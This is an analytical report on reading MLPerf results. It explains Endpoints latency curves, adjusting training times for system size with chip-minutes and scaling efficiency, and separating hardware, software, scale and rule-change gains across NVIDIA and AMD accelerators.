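MLPerf Endpoints measures a system at many levels of demand, because a company that runs a chatbot may need a response speed between the server and interactive limits, or well beyond both. MLCommons (2026) gives two other reasons for creating it. The first is that the older load generator runs on the same machine as the model, whereas most customers reach a model over a network, through an application programming interface (API). The second is that two rounds a year are too few when important models come out every few weeks.

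The Endpoints test program needs only the web address of a service, so it can test a rented cloud service as well as a company's own servers. Its timings can include delays that the older benchmark leaves out. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, explains that a TTFT measured by the customer includes delays from the network, security checks and any gateway in between, while one measured at the software that runs the model includes only queueing and prompt processing time.

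Endpoints controls demand through concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. At each level it records throughput, TTFT and interactivity, which is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two points from the results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72:

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | 90% of first tokens within |
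|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 s |

A press release could accurately quote either point. Total throughput is 61 times as high at the second, but each user receives text at a fifth of the speed and may wait nine seconds for it to start.

Submitters measure between 7 and 32 points. An MLCommons program checks that each entry has at least one point in each of four regions, from low latency to high throughput. It also checks run length, the number of completed requests and accuracy. The regions depend on the maximum concurrency the submitter declares, so "high throughput" can mean very different levels of demand on two systems. It is better to compare the systems at the same interactivity.

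The published curves are drawn in steps, with no credit for performance between measured points. MLCommons chose this because a smooth line could suggest speeds that the system never reached, for example if it runs out of memory between two points. But it makes comparisons depend on where each submitter measured. NVIDIA (2026) compares two systems at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user, using a point at 50.4 for Vera Rubin and one at 56.2 for the older GB300. The GB300 was therefore serving each user faster than the comparison required, and could probably have handled more users at exactly 50.

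Sources also define interactivity differently. MLCommons' checker divides total throughput by concurrency, which gives 40.4 for that Vera Rubin point. NVIDIA gives 50.4, which it calls "end-to-end average interactivity". Comparing two systems using a different method for each would therefore be off by about a quarter.

MLCommons released a demonstration version of Endpoints in March 2026, and the v1.0 results followed in November. NVIDIA says it worked to lead the definition of the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution when its chips do well. The v1.0 workload imitates AI agents that write code or carry out office tasks. In the longer sessions, the typical input to the model grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Much of this input repeats from one request to the next, and NVIDIA's entries save time by reusing earlier calculations. Improvements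 in such reuse can therefore raise an Endpoints score without raising an offline score in the older suite.

Endpoints has its own divisions. NVIDIA's v1.0 results are in the Standardized division, where entries must include source code.

Submitters can enter results at any time and add points to a curve later, so a citation should include the date of retrieval. In NVIDIA's comparison, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result was provisional and could still change during peer review.

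Verification may not cover every number that a company derives from a result. CoreWeave reports a verified 441,740 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 in Endpoints v0.7, from July 2026, but labels its figure of 6,496 per GPU as unverified. The verified result would not have counted in the older server scenario, because at least 5% of requests waited 5.77 seconds or more for a first token, and the server limit allows only 1% to wait longer than two seconds.

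## Choosing results to compare and adjusting for system size

Record times are a poor guide to chip progress because the systems that set them vary so much in size. On Llama 3.1 405B, the best time in NVIDIA's lists of leading results fell from 10 minutes in November 2025 to 7.07 minutes in June 2026. But the winning system grew from 5,120 GPUs to 8,192, so the run took 13% more total GPU time. On the image generator Flux.1, the best time rose from 12.5 minutes to 17.1, but the run used 39% less GPU time because the winning system shrank from 1,152 GPUs to 512.

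### A selection checklist

These checks are listed in order of use. The first five rule out results, while the last usually allows only an approximate match.

1. Use the same benchmark and quality target. MLPerf's category names can outlast the models behind them. In MLCommons' list of training benchmarks, the large language model was GPT-3 up to v4.1, with a target of 2.69, and then became Llama 3.1 405B, with a target of 5.6. The recommendation category has also changed models, most recently in v6.1. Anyone who joins up the times in such a category is partly measuring the change of test.

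2. Use only the closed division. HPE's statement in MLCommons' collection for Training v6.0 shows how much open-division settings can matter. On a single GB300 rack, HPE cut the time for Llama 3.1 405B from 475 minutes to 158 by shortening the warm-up of the learning rate. Smaller batches brought it down to 50 minutes. That is a 9.5-fold gain with no change of chip.

3. For inference, use the same scenario, because one system can score much higher offline than in the server scenario. Training has no scenarios, so this check does not apply there.

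4. Use systems in the available category. MLCommons' *New MLPerf Training v4.1 Benchmarks Highlight Industry’s Focus on New Systems* (2024) describes preview entries on accelerators that would become generally available only in the next round, so a trend that included them would date those chips about six months too early.

5. Use verified results, and look for corrections in the change log. After its v6.1 entries, NVIDIA reran three benchmarks on Vera Rubin with newer software and got shorter times, which are unverified. Comparing those with the official GB300 times would give Vera Rubin the benefit of extra tuning.

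6. Use similar numbers of accelerators. HardverFokusz.hu reports that AMD's cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs had the top DeepSeek-R1 scores in the September 2026 inference round, while NVIDIA entered 288 GPUs. In April, NVIDIA's 288 GB300s had reached 2.49 million tokens per second offline, or 8,661 each. A 512-GPU cluster could beat that total with only 4,872 tokens per second from each GPU.

### Chip-minutes and scaling efficiency

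Often no two suitable results have the same number of accelerators. For training, the simplest adjustment is to calculate the total accelerator time:

*chip-minutes = number of accelerators × time to train in minutes*

This is close to what a customer who rents by the GPU-hour would pay for. A system of 100 chips that takes 10 minutes uses 1,000 chip-minutes. If 200 of the same chips take 6 minutes, they use 1,200, so the larger system finishes sooner but does less with each chip. Scaling efficiency measures that loss:

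*scaling efficiency = (time on small system ÷ time on large system) ÷ (chips in large system ÷ chips in small system)*

Here, doubling the chips gives a speedup of 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67, so the efficiency is 1.67 ÷ 2, or 83%. Dividing the small system's chip-minutes by the large system's gives the same answer (1,000 ÷ 1,200).

Chip-minutes are an imperfect measure of a chip because, as the identity shows, they fully correct for system size only when scaling efficiency is 100%. When efficiency is lower, a small system has an advantage over a large one, and a comparison between them reflects both the quality of the chips and the efficiency lost by connecting more of them.

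### A worked example with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best current benchmark for seeing this because submitters have run it on systems of 256 to 10,240 GPUs. In the table, the June GB300 times come from CoreWeave and the November times come from NVIDIA. The GB200 time comes from What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an investor's analysis of the official results.

| Round | Accelerator | Number | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
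|---|---|---|---|---|
| v6.0, June 2026 | GB200 | 8,192 | 3.34 | 27,361 |
| v6.0 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,548 |
| v6.0 | GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,657 |
| v6.0 | GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,346 |
| v6.1, November 2026 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| v6.1 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |
| v6.1 | Vera Rubin | 256 | about 16 | about 4,100 |

Neither the record times nor the chip-minutes of Vera Rubin and GB300 give a sensible estimate of how much the chip improved, because the GB300 system had eight times as many GPUs. Vera Rubin looks worse by record time, since its best result is more than twice as long as the 2.02 minutes that GB300 had already achieved. By chip-minutes, it looks almost four times as good (16,548 ÷ 4,239).

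The two 1,024-GPU results are much better evidence. They come from the same round, and *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both are in the closed division. Vera Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as the GB300. Matching its time would take 1,986 GB300s if they scaled perfectly, and more in practice, so the advantage for a company with a deadline is a little larger than 1.94 times.

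Comparing June with November is riskier because, unlike the 1.94 figure, it assumes that the DeepSeek-V3 target and rules stayed the same. That is worth checking in the rules for each round, since MLPerf changed other parts of the suite. Llama 3.1 405B is not among the seven benchmarks that NVIDIA lists for v6.1, and the recommendation model and reinforcement learning test are new.

The largest runs in November used 10,240 GPUs. Koparkar reports one on GB300 and one on the older GB200 but doesn't give their times. NVIDIA says its GB300 run was the fastest of the round on this benchmark. The GB300 run very likely used far more chip-minutes than Vera Rubin did. If GB300 had scaled perfectly from 1,024 GPUs, 10,240 would have taken 48 seconds and used the same 8,223 chip-minutes, nearly twice Vera Rubin's total. To match Vera Rubin, the run would have had to finish in 25 seconds.

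### Adjusting for size with a curve

Several results from the same submitter, chip and round allow a better correction. A simple model of training time is

*time = F + W ÷ N*

where *N* is the number of accelerators, *W* is the work they can share, in chip-minutes, and *F* is the time that does not shrink as the system grows. CoreWeave's results for 2,048 and 8,192 GPUs give a *W* of about 9,600 and an *F* of about 0.85 minutes. For 4,096 GPUs the model then predicts 3.19 minutes, and CoreWeave measured 3.09, so the fit is decent. The part that does not shrink was about 15% of the run on 2,048 GPUs and 42% of the run on 8,192.

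For a 1,024-GPU system in June, the model predicts 10.2 minutes, or roughly 10,500 chip-minutes. The actual GB300 results fell from 16,548 chip-minutes in June to 8,223 in November. By this estimate, using a smaller system accounts for a factor of about 1.6, and the remaining factor of about 1.3 must come from better software, differences between the submitters or errors in the model. A curve fitted to two points should not be trusted much outside their range, but using it is a lot better than treating the whole twofold drop as progress.

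### Why efficiency falls as systems grow

*F* covers several kinds of overhead, and communication is the most obvious. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to a few specialized parts of the model, called experts, which can be on different GPUs. The GPUs therefore have to exchange a lot of data in bursts, and a heavily used expert may receive data from many GPUs at once. This traffic uses very fast links within a rack, but larger systems also have to send it over the data center's network. NVIDIA's engineers overlapped nearly all of this exchange with computation in the main part of the run, which made training 8% faster.

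GPUs also lose time waiting for one another. Training software splits the model's layers among groups of GPUs that work in sequence, so a slow group leaves the others idle. Balancing the groups saved NVIDIA 4%. Small delays matter more in a large system, because one late GPU can hold up thousands. NVIDIA found that irregular delays from the host processors could cascade in clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs, and it removed the delays by running each whole training step on the GPUs.

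Batch size limits the gains from adding chips, even if the hardware scales perfectly. A batch of 4,608 samples gives each GPU 4.5 samples in a 1,024-GPU system but only about 0.6 in an 8,192-GPU system. The batch therefore has to grow with the system, which increases the number of samples needed for training. With the 56% increase in samples seen in the Llama 3.1 405B reference runs, a system with four times the chips, batch size and throughput would train only 2.56 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 64%. Mattson (2020) adds that time to train varies more at large batch sizes, so results from the biggest systems are also noisier.

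Other overheads, such as a pause between training and a quality check, hardly depend on system size. A six-second pause is 1% of a ten-minute run but 5% of a two-minute run.

Small jobs reach these limits sooner. What The Chip Happened reports that 8 GB300s fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in 5.6 minutes, while 512 took 0.4 minutes. That is 14 times as fast with 64 times as many GPUs, an efficiency of 22%. Cisco, which makes network equipment, reports an efficiency of 76–80% when the number of GPUs is doubled once to train language models from scratch. The largest of these models has about 20 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

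NVIDIA's figure for Vera Rubin's scaling efficiency is about 97% when going from 256 GPUs to 1,024. CoreWeave's times for GB300 give 69% for another fourfold increase, from 2,048 GPUs to 8,192, though CoreWeave calls this "near-linear". Most of the difference probably comes from measuring Vera Rubin at a smaller size, since the curve fitted to CoreWeave's results implies that GB300 would have had an efficiency of about 94% between 256 and 1,024 GPUs.

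For the same reason, the 97% efficiency is not a sound basis for predicting how long a much larger Vera Rubin system would take. If every further quadrupling were 97% efficient, 8,192 GPUs would finish in about 0.54 minutes, but efficiency will probably fall well before that size. Faster chips also make good scaling harder because they leave less computing time to overlap with communication.

### What counts as one accelerator

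Chip-minutes count every accelerator as one unit, but accelerators have been getting bigger. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component, which may hold several dies. NVIDIA's H200 has one large compute die per package, and its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs have two. MLPerf's required system description has fields for the number of accelerators per node, their model name and their memory, but not for the number of dies.

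NVIDIA has counted GPUs both by die and by package. In 2025 it announced the Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, after its 144 dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, after its 72 packages. Counting dies would make the 1,024-GPU result a 2,048-GPU result with twice the chip-minutes.

The table shows how the choice of unit affects four comparisons. Each number is the first-named chip's performance divided by the other's. The rack figures assume every rack uses all 72 of its GPUs. A dash means the comparison has no standard rack or no power figure.

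| Comparison | Per package | Per die | Per rack | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 and H200, Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 5.4 | 2.7 | – | – |
| Vera Rubin and GB300, DeepSeek-V3 training | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | – |
| Vera Rubin and GB300, Kimi K3 inference | 28 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| H200 and GH200, Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 1.30–1.35 | 1.30–1.35 | – | 0.95–0.98 |

The package is the natural default unit for comparison because customers buy packages and MLPerf reports them. But a long trend in performance per package will include a jump when NVIDIA went from one die to two dies per package. That jump is a real gain for the buyer, but it took about twice as much silicon, so it would be unwise to expect the same gain from every generation.

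Counting dies removes the jump. This works reasonably well for NVIDIA's recent GPUs, which all use very large dies, but poorly for comparisons between companies. AMD's MI355X, which has eight smaller compute dies, performs about as well as NVIDIA's two-die B200 on Llama 2 70B but would appear only a quarter as good per die.

Racks matter because the links between GPUs affect the result. Sixty-four GPUs in one NVL72 rack share a fast network that 64 GPUs in eight ordinary servers do not have, so a comparison at equal GPU counts measures some of the rack's benefit along with the chip's. But the number of racks can be ambiguous because some of the GPUs in a rack may be unused. Quanta Cloud Technology, a server maker, used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in its rack to make the result easier to compare with clusters of eight-GPU servers. Counting all 72 would lower its performance per GPU by 11%. A system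 with 1,024 GPUs could occupy 16 racks with 64 GPUs in use in each, or a little over 14 full racks.

Comparing performance per watt instead of per chip can reverse a ranking. KRAI, a benchmarking company, found that fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 30–35% longer on NVIDIA's GH200 than on the same number of H200s, but it observed power draw of about 510 watts for each GH200 and 700 for each H200. The GH200 therefore performed slightly better per watt, and KRAI concludes that power largely explains the difference in speed.

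The comparison on Kimi K3, a large open model built for AI agents, uses Koparkar's figures for MLPerf Endpoints. The 32 Vera Rubin GPUs ran at 100.89 kilowatts and the 48 GB300s at 60 kilowatts, so each Vera Rubin GPU used about 2.5 times as much power. This accounts for the gap between the 28-fold advantage per GPU and the 11-fold advantage per watt. The Vera Rubin result is provisional, and the systems were handling very different loads, with 1,024 requests at once on Vera Rubin and 48 on GB300. The power ratio may therefore be quite different in training. If a Vera Rubin GPU drew 1.94 times as much power as a GB300 while training DeepSeek-V3, it would have no advantage per watt on that benchmark.

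## Separating hardware gains from software gains

Two results on the same number of chips can still differ for reasons other than the chips. A later round brings newer software and sometimes a different target or new rules. One way to keep track is to write the gain as a product:

*total gain = hardware × software × scale × rules*

Each factor is a ratio of speeds, so 2 means twice as fast and 0.9 means 10% slower. Hardware is the gain from replacing the old chips with an equal number of new ones. Software is the gain from everything submitters can change on a given chip. Scale is the ratio of the new number of chips to the old, multiplied by scaling efficiency. Rules is the effect of changes to the test. For example, if a higher quality target means training needs 10% more samples, the rules factor is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91.

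Percentages don't add up across these factors. If new chips double the speed and new software adds 50%, the system is three times as fast, a gain of 200%. Adding 100% and 50% leaves a quarter of that gain unassigned. Logarithms solve this because they turn a product into a sum:

*hardware's share = log(hardware) ÷ log(total gain)*

Here hardware's share is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%, and software's is 37%. Any base of logarithm gives the same shares.

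Published results rarely give the factors directly, but some pairs of results hold most of them fixed.

| Comparison | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|
| Same chip and number of chips, two rounds | Software × rules |
| Two chips, same number of each, same round | Hardware × any difference in how good their software is |
| Same chip and round, two system sizes | Scale |

### The same chip in two rounds

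Between MLPerf's first two training rounds, average performance on 16 chips rose 1.3-fold on unchanged hardware. This gain combines the effects of software improvements and rule changes. Higher quality targets lowered the measured gain, while starting the clock later raised it. Mattson and colleagues mention one translation benchmark that got both a higher target, 24 instead of 21.8, and an improved model. The software gain alone cannot be recovered from the average.

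The record times from those rounds are much weaker evidence because system size increased sharply. Mattson and colleagues call the 5.5-fold increase an average in the text but a maximum in a figure caption.

Recent rounds offer cleaner pairs of results to compare. The table combines NVIDIA's figures for inference on the GB300 and training on Blackwell (the generation before the GB300's Blackwell Ultra) with figures from Arunachalam and colleagues for AMD's chips. The B200 figure comes from the cloud company Lambda, which compared its own entry with an earlier one from Lenovo on the same type of system. The rounds in each pair are five to seven months apart.

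| Chip | Benchmark | Rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 inference, server | v5.1 to v6.0 | 2.77 |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 inference, offline | v5.1 to v6.0 | 1.68 |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B inference, server | v5.1 to v6.0 | 1.52 |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B inference, offline | v5.1 to v6.0 | 1.21 |
| B200 | Llama 3.1 8B inference | v5.1 to v6.0 | up to 1.09 |
| Blackwell | Llama 3.1 405B training | v5.0 to v5.1 | 1.42 |
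| MI355X | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | v5.1 to v6.0 | 1.19 |
| MI350X | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | v5.1 to v6.0 | 1.16 |
| MI355X | Llama 3.1 8B training | v5.1 to v6.0 | 1.13 |
| MI350X | Llama 3.1 8B training | v5.1 to v6.0 | 1.11 |

AMD describes its gains as improvements in score. If a 19% improvement means that training time fell by 19%, speed rose by a factor of 1.23 rather than 1.19.

The gain of 2.77 started from an unusually immature baseline, because both the GB300 and the DeepSeek-R1 benchmark were new in v5.1 and engineers had had little time to fit one to the other. NVIDIA attributes the improvement mainly to faster kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, and to spreading incoming prompts more evenly among the GPUs. Its engineers also merged some of the kernels. The improved result came from a different company, the cloud provider Nebius, so some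 of the gain may reflect better tuning rather than newer software. System size is a less likely explanation, because Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* reports linear scaling from smaller GB300 systems up to a full rack.

Software changes can produce large gains without a new chip, and a single kernel can account for most of the improvement. On Flux.1, AMD gained 28% by replacing the default kernel for one normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a suitable range. Further tuning of that kernel and three other changes added 3%, 5.3%, 4.1% and 0.5%. The five gains multiply to a factor of 1.45, and the replacement kernel accounts for 66% of that on a logarithmic scale.

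Large early gains don't continue at the same rate. The September 2026 inference round extends the GB300 series to three rounds. In figures from NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, the throughput of a 288-GPU system on DeepSeek-R1 rose between v6.0 and v6.1 by a factor of 1.30 in the server scenario and 1.08 offline. A projection of 2.77 every six months would have given a factor of 7.7 over a year. Other benchmarks may have gained more in the second period, since NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports software gains of up to 1.6 times between those rounds.

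System size has to match here too. In the server scenario, the 288-GPU system reached 7,042 tokens per second per GPU in v6.1, while single racks reached 8,064 in v6.0. Comparing those two results would make the software look 13% slower.

### Two chips in the same round

When two chips are compared in the same round, both run under the same rules and with software from the same date. NVIDIA published such a comparison for every benchmark in Training v6.1, always with equal numbers of GPUs.

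| Benchmark | Task | GPUs of each type | Vera Rubin speed ÷ GB300 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Language model training | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Language model training | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model training | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| Flux.1 | Image generator training | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
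| DLRMv4 | Recommender training | 128 | 1.4 |

All seven gains are too large to be noise, but NVIDIA rounds them, so the difference between gains of 1.4 and 1.5 means little. The gains also come from six Vera Rubin entries and five GB300 entries, so some of the differences between benchmarks could reflect how well particular submitters tuned their systems.

DeepSeek-V3 is the outlier, so its ratio is a poor guide to AI training in general. It is the largest of the seven models and ran on the most GPUs. It also sends a lot of data between GPUs, so faster links may have helped as much as faster arithmetic. The other two mixture-of-experts benchmarks, gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3.5, improved by factors of 1.6 and 1.4 on a single rack's worth of GPUs, so the mixture-of-experts design alone doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's factor of 2.

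The previous generation change was smaller. NVIDIA reported a speedup of "up to 1.6x" for the GB300 over the GB200 in Training v6.0, but the speedup on DeepSeek-V3 varied with cluster size. It was 1.65x on 8,192 GPUs and only 1.42x on 4,096, where the hardware news site Wccftech lists 4.384 minutes for the GB200 and 3.092 for the GB300. The GB300 clusters lost less efficiency when they doubled in size, perhaps because of their network or the submitter's tuning, so 1.42x is the better estimate of the gain from the chip itself.

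For inference, the v6.1 throughputs in NVIDIA's performance hub allow the same calculation for both generation changes. The ratios below are per GPU, and a dash means NVIDIA lists no suitable pair.

| Model | Scenario | Vera Rubin ÷ GB300 | GB300 ÷ GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2.32 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 2.51 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Offline | 1.83 | – |
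| Qwen3-VL 235B | Server | 1.92 | – |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Interactive | 3.74 | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Offline | – | 1.31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | – | 1.29 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | – | 1.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | Offline | – | 1.27 |
| Llama 2 70B | Server | – | 1.04 |

NVIDIA's headline figure for Vera Rubin in that round is "up to 3.7x", which matches the gain on the interactive test of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. The offline gains are half as large.

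Vera Rubin's gain over the previous generation is largest in the interactive scenario, where memory speed matters most, while the GB300's is almost zero there. The GB300's result fits NVIDIA's list of its improvements over the GB200, which includes 1.5 times as much four-bit arithmetic, faster processing of attention layers and more memory, but not faster memory.

The entries in the Vera Rubin column were previews, so their software may have been unfinished. The offline and server results on DeepSeek-R1 also compare 72 Vera Rubin GPUs with 288 GB300s. NVIDIA reports 99% efficiency in scaling from one GB300 rack to four, which would make the difference in system size unimportant, but it doesn't say in which scenario. HardverFokusz.hu reports a Vera Rubin advantage of 95%, while the server results imply 132%. The lower figure could come from a comparison with a single GB300 rack, so a cautious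 ratio for the server scenario is about 2.

Lambda also tried to isolate the effect of hardware by comparing the GB300 with the B200 on GPT-OSS 120B. It found gains of 1.29x offline and 1.22x in the server scenario. Lambda calls the difference "pure hardware" because both systems used the same inference software and number formats. That is a slight overstatement, because nobody had entered a four-GPU B200 system and Lambda instead halved the results of eight-GPU systems from other submitters, who may have tuned them differently. The GB300 also has a different host processor. Even so, the gains are close to those between the GB300 and GB200 on the same model.

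### Immature software and neglected software

Same-round comparisons share a calendar date, but the two chips' software can be at very different stages.

Immature software on a new chip makes the hardware gain look smaller than it is. Engineers may have had only weeks with the final product, while they have been improving the old chip's code for a year or more. NVIDIA calls the GB300 baseline in Training v6.1 highly optimized and the Vera Rubin results early. Based on NVIDIA's unverified reruns, the speedups of Vera Rubin over GB300 on Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and the recommender will probably rise.

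Neglected software on the old chip makes the hardware gain look larger than it is. A company with a new chip to sell has less reason to spend engineers' time on the old one, and it may stop submitting results for the old chip. A comparison then has to use the old chip's result from an earlier round, so software improvements that would have helped both chips are counted as gains for the new one.

Figures from outside MLPerf show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* lists training speeds per GPU with NVIDIA's Megatron Core software. The GB300 reached 1,088 trillion operations per second in November 2025 and 1,648 trillion in June 2026, compared with 606 trillion for the GB200. The GB300 is 1.8 times as fast as the GB200 using the earlier figure and 2.7 times as fast using the later one. Since its peak four-bit speed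 is only 1.5 times that of the GB200, software very likely accounts for a good deal of the 2.7-fold gain.

The best protection is to have both chips in both rounds. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to providing this for the GB200 and GB300. In v5.1, NVIDIA's figure for the GB300's advantage was up to 45%. If that refers to the offline scenario, the throughputs in tokens per second per GPU were:

| Round | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 ÷ GB200 |
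|---|---|---|---|
| v5.1, September 2025 | about 4,030 | 5,842 | 1.45 |
| v6.1, September 2026 | 7,261 | 9,393 | 1.29 |
| Gain on the same chip | 1.80 | 1.61 | |

The total gain from the old chip with old software to the new chip with new software is 2.33x, and hardware's share of it depends on which is changed first. Changing the chip first gives 1.45x for hardware and 1.61x for software, so hardware's share is 44%. Changing the software first gives 1.80x for software and 1.29x for hardware, so hardware's share is 30%. Neither order is more correct. The geometric mean of the two hardware ratios is 1.37x, or a 37% share, which is a reasonable single estimate if it is reported with the 30% to 44% range.

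In this case, the older chip gained more from a year of software work than the newer one. We therefore cannot safely make the usual assumption that a new chip will pull ahead as its software matures, particularly when the benchmark is as new as the chip.

Comparing results across rounds without this check can make an older chip look faster than a newer one. In the server scenario, the GB300 produced 2,907 tokens per second per GPU at its debut. A year later the older GB200 produced 5,550, nearly twice as many.

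### Number formats

Moving from FP8 to FP4 requires both hardware and software, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. The chip must have circuits for four-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA's Hopper generation, including the H200, lacks. NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs can do twice as many FP4 operations as FP8 operations per clock cycle, and Blackwell Ultra GPUs can do three times as many.

Engineers also need a training recipe that still reaches the quality target. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so AMD's recipe gives each group of 32 numbers a shared eight-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per number. One unusually large value could force a scale so coarse that the others in its group lose most of their detail. To prevent this, AMD's software first applies a mathematical rotation that spreads large values across the group and whose effects cancel out later in the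 calculation.

Arunachalam and colleagues traced most of the instability in FP4 training to rounding the weight gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter. Randomized rounding and randomized rotations did not stabilize the full training recipe, but a fixed rotation did. NVIDIA's first FP4 entries, in Training v5.1, switched to FP8 for the last few training steps to recover accuracy.

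The gain in training speed is far smaller than the gain in peak arithmetic rate. FP4 doubles the MI355X's peak rate, yet FP4 and better kernels together improved the chip's training performance by only 13–19% between rounds. One reason is that FP4 speeds up only the large matrix multiplications. If those took a third of the training time and ran twice as fast, the whole run would be 1.2 times as fast. Similarly, when NVIDIA moved the attention calculations of Llama 3.1 8B from 16 bits to FP8, the attention kernel ran up to 1.3 times as fast, but the whole run gained only 5%.

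In a same-chip comparison, all of the FP4 gain counts as a software gain, because the chip had FP4 circuits in both rounds but did not use them in the earlier one. In a comparison between a chip with FP4 circuits and one without them, it counts as a hardware gain. The classification can therefore depend on when the vendor finishes its FP4 recipe. If AMD had finished its recipe in time for the MI355X's debut in v5.1, the gain would have looked like part of the new chip.

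AMD's fine-tuning result on Llama 2 70B became 3.5 times as fast in a year, from the MI300X in v5.0 to the MI355X in v6.0. AMD attributes this gain to new hardware, better software and FP4. The MI355X became 1.19 times as fast between v5.1 and v6.0, so FP4 can account for at most a factor of 1.19, or 14% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 2.94 combines the effects of the new chip and software improvements made before FP4.

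### A full decomposition

Llama 3.1 405B has enough published results to estimate every factor. The comparison is between a system of 2,560 Hopper GPUs in Training v5.0, from June 2025, and NVIDIA's record with 5,120 Blackwell GPUs in v5.1, five months later. NVIDIA reports that the record run took 10 minutes. It also reports that 2,560 Blackwell GPUs took 18.79 minutes in v5.1, three times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs, so the Hopper system must have taken about 56.4 minutes. Going from 56.4 minutes to 10 is a total gain of a factor of 5.64.

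1. Scale comes from the two Blackwell results in v5.1. Doubling the number of GPUs cut the time from 18.79 minutes to 10, a gain of 1.88. That is a factor of 2 for the extra GPUs and 0.94 for scaling efficiency.
2. Software comes from Blackwell results in both rounds. Performance per GPU rose by 42% between a system of 2,496 GPUs in v5.0 and one of 2,560 in v5.1. The factor of 1.42 includes the move to FP4.
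3. Hardware is what remains of the threefold gain over Hopper, so 3 ÷ 1.42, or 2.11. It amounts to comparing the two generations within v5.0, before either used FP4.
4. The rules factor is 1, on the assumption that no rule change affected the times, because the model and the quality target were the same in both rounds.

| Factor | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, Hopper to Blackwell | 2.11 | 43% |
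| Software, including FP4 | 1.42 | 20% |
| Number of GPUs | 2.00 | 40% |
| Scaling efficiency | 0.94 | −4% |
| Rules | 1.00 | 0% |
| Total | 5.64 | 100% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. Efficiency has a negative share because it reduced the gain. NVIDIA rounds the threefold gain, which could be anywhere from 2.95 to 3.05, so the hardware factor could be anywhere from 2.08 to 2.15.

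When NVIDIA announced the record, it compared the 10 minutes with a different baseline, the fastest Blackwell result from the previous round five months earlier, and reported a 2.7-fold speedup. That earlier result came from the 2,496-GPU system. Both systems used Blackwell GPUs, so none of the speedup came from newer chips. Software, including FP4, accounts for 35% of it and the larger system for the other 65%.

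The hardware share of the threefold gain per GPU depends on whether FP4 counts as hardware or software. NVIDIA doesn't separate FP4's contribution from that of its other software improvements, so the table shows results for two possible values. The 1.2 figure is only a guess suggested by AMD's gains on smaller models, and 1.42 is the extreme case in which FP4 accounts for the entire combined improvement.

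| Treatment of FP4 | Hardware | Software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as software | 2.11 | 1.42 | 68% |
| Counts as hardware, worth 1.2 | 2.54 | 1.18 | 85% |
| Counts as hardware, worth 1.42 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Whether to count gains from FP4 as hardware or software depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to replace Hopper GPUs should count them as hardware, because no software update can give Hopper the necessary circuits. For someone who already owns Blackwell GPUs, they are software gains because they require no new purchase, although an ordinary user may gain less than NVIDIA's engineers did. In a forecast, it is better to treat number formats as a separate factor, because training has gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 in a few chip generations, leaving very little room for further reductions.

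## Building a long-run trend when the benchmarks change

A forecaster usually wants a rate of progress over several years, and that means joining up many rounds. MLCommons and NVIDIA have published long-run figures of their own, and MLCommons often sets them against Moore's law. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a factor of 1.41 a year. To compare an MLPerf gain with it, convert the gain to an annual rate:

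*annual rate = gain^(1 ÷ years)*

### Published long-run claims

The largest well-documented claim is from November 2023, when insideHPC's *MLPerf Training and HPC Benchmark Show 49X Performance Gains in 5 Years* reported a 49-fold improvement over the first results. In a note to its mailing list, MLCommons gave a range of 32- to 49-fold for the oldest benchmarks and labeled the figures as the best results from closed-division systems. Moore's law would give a 5.5-fold improvement over the same period.

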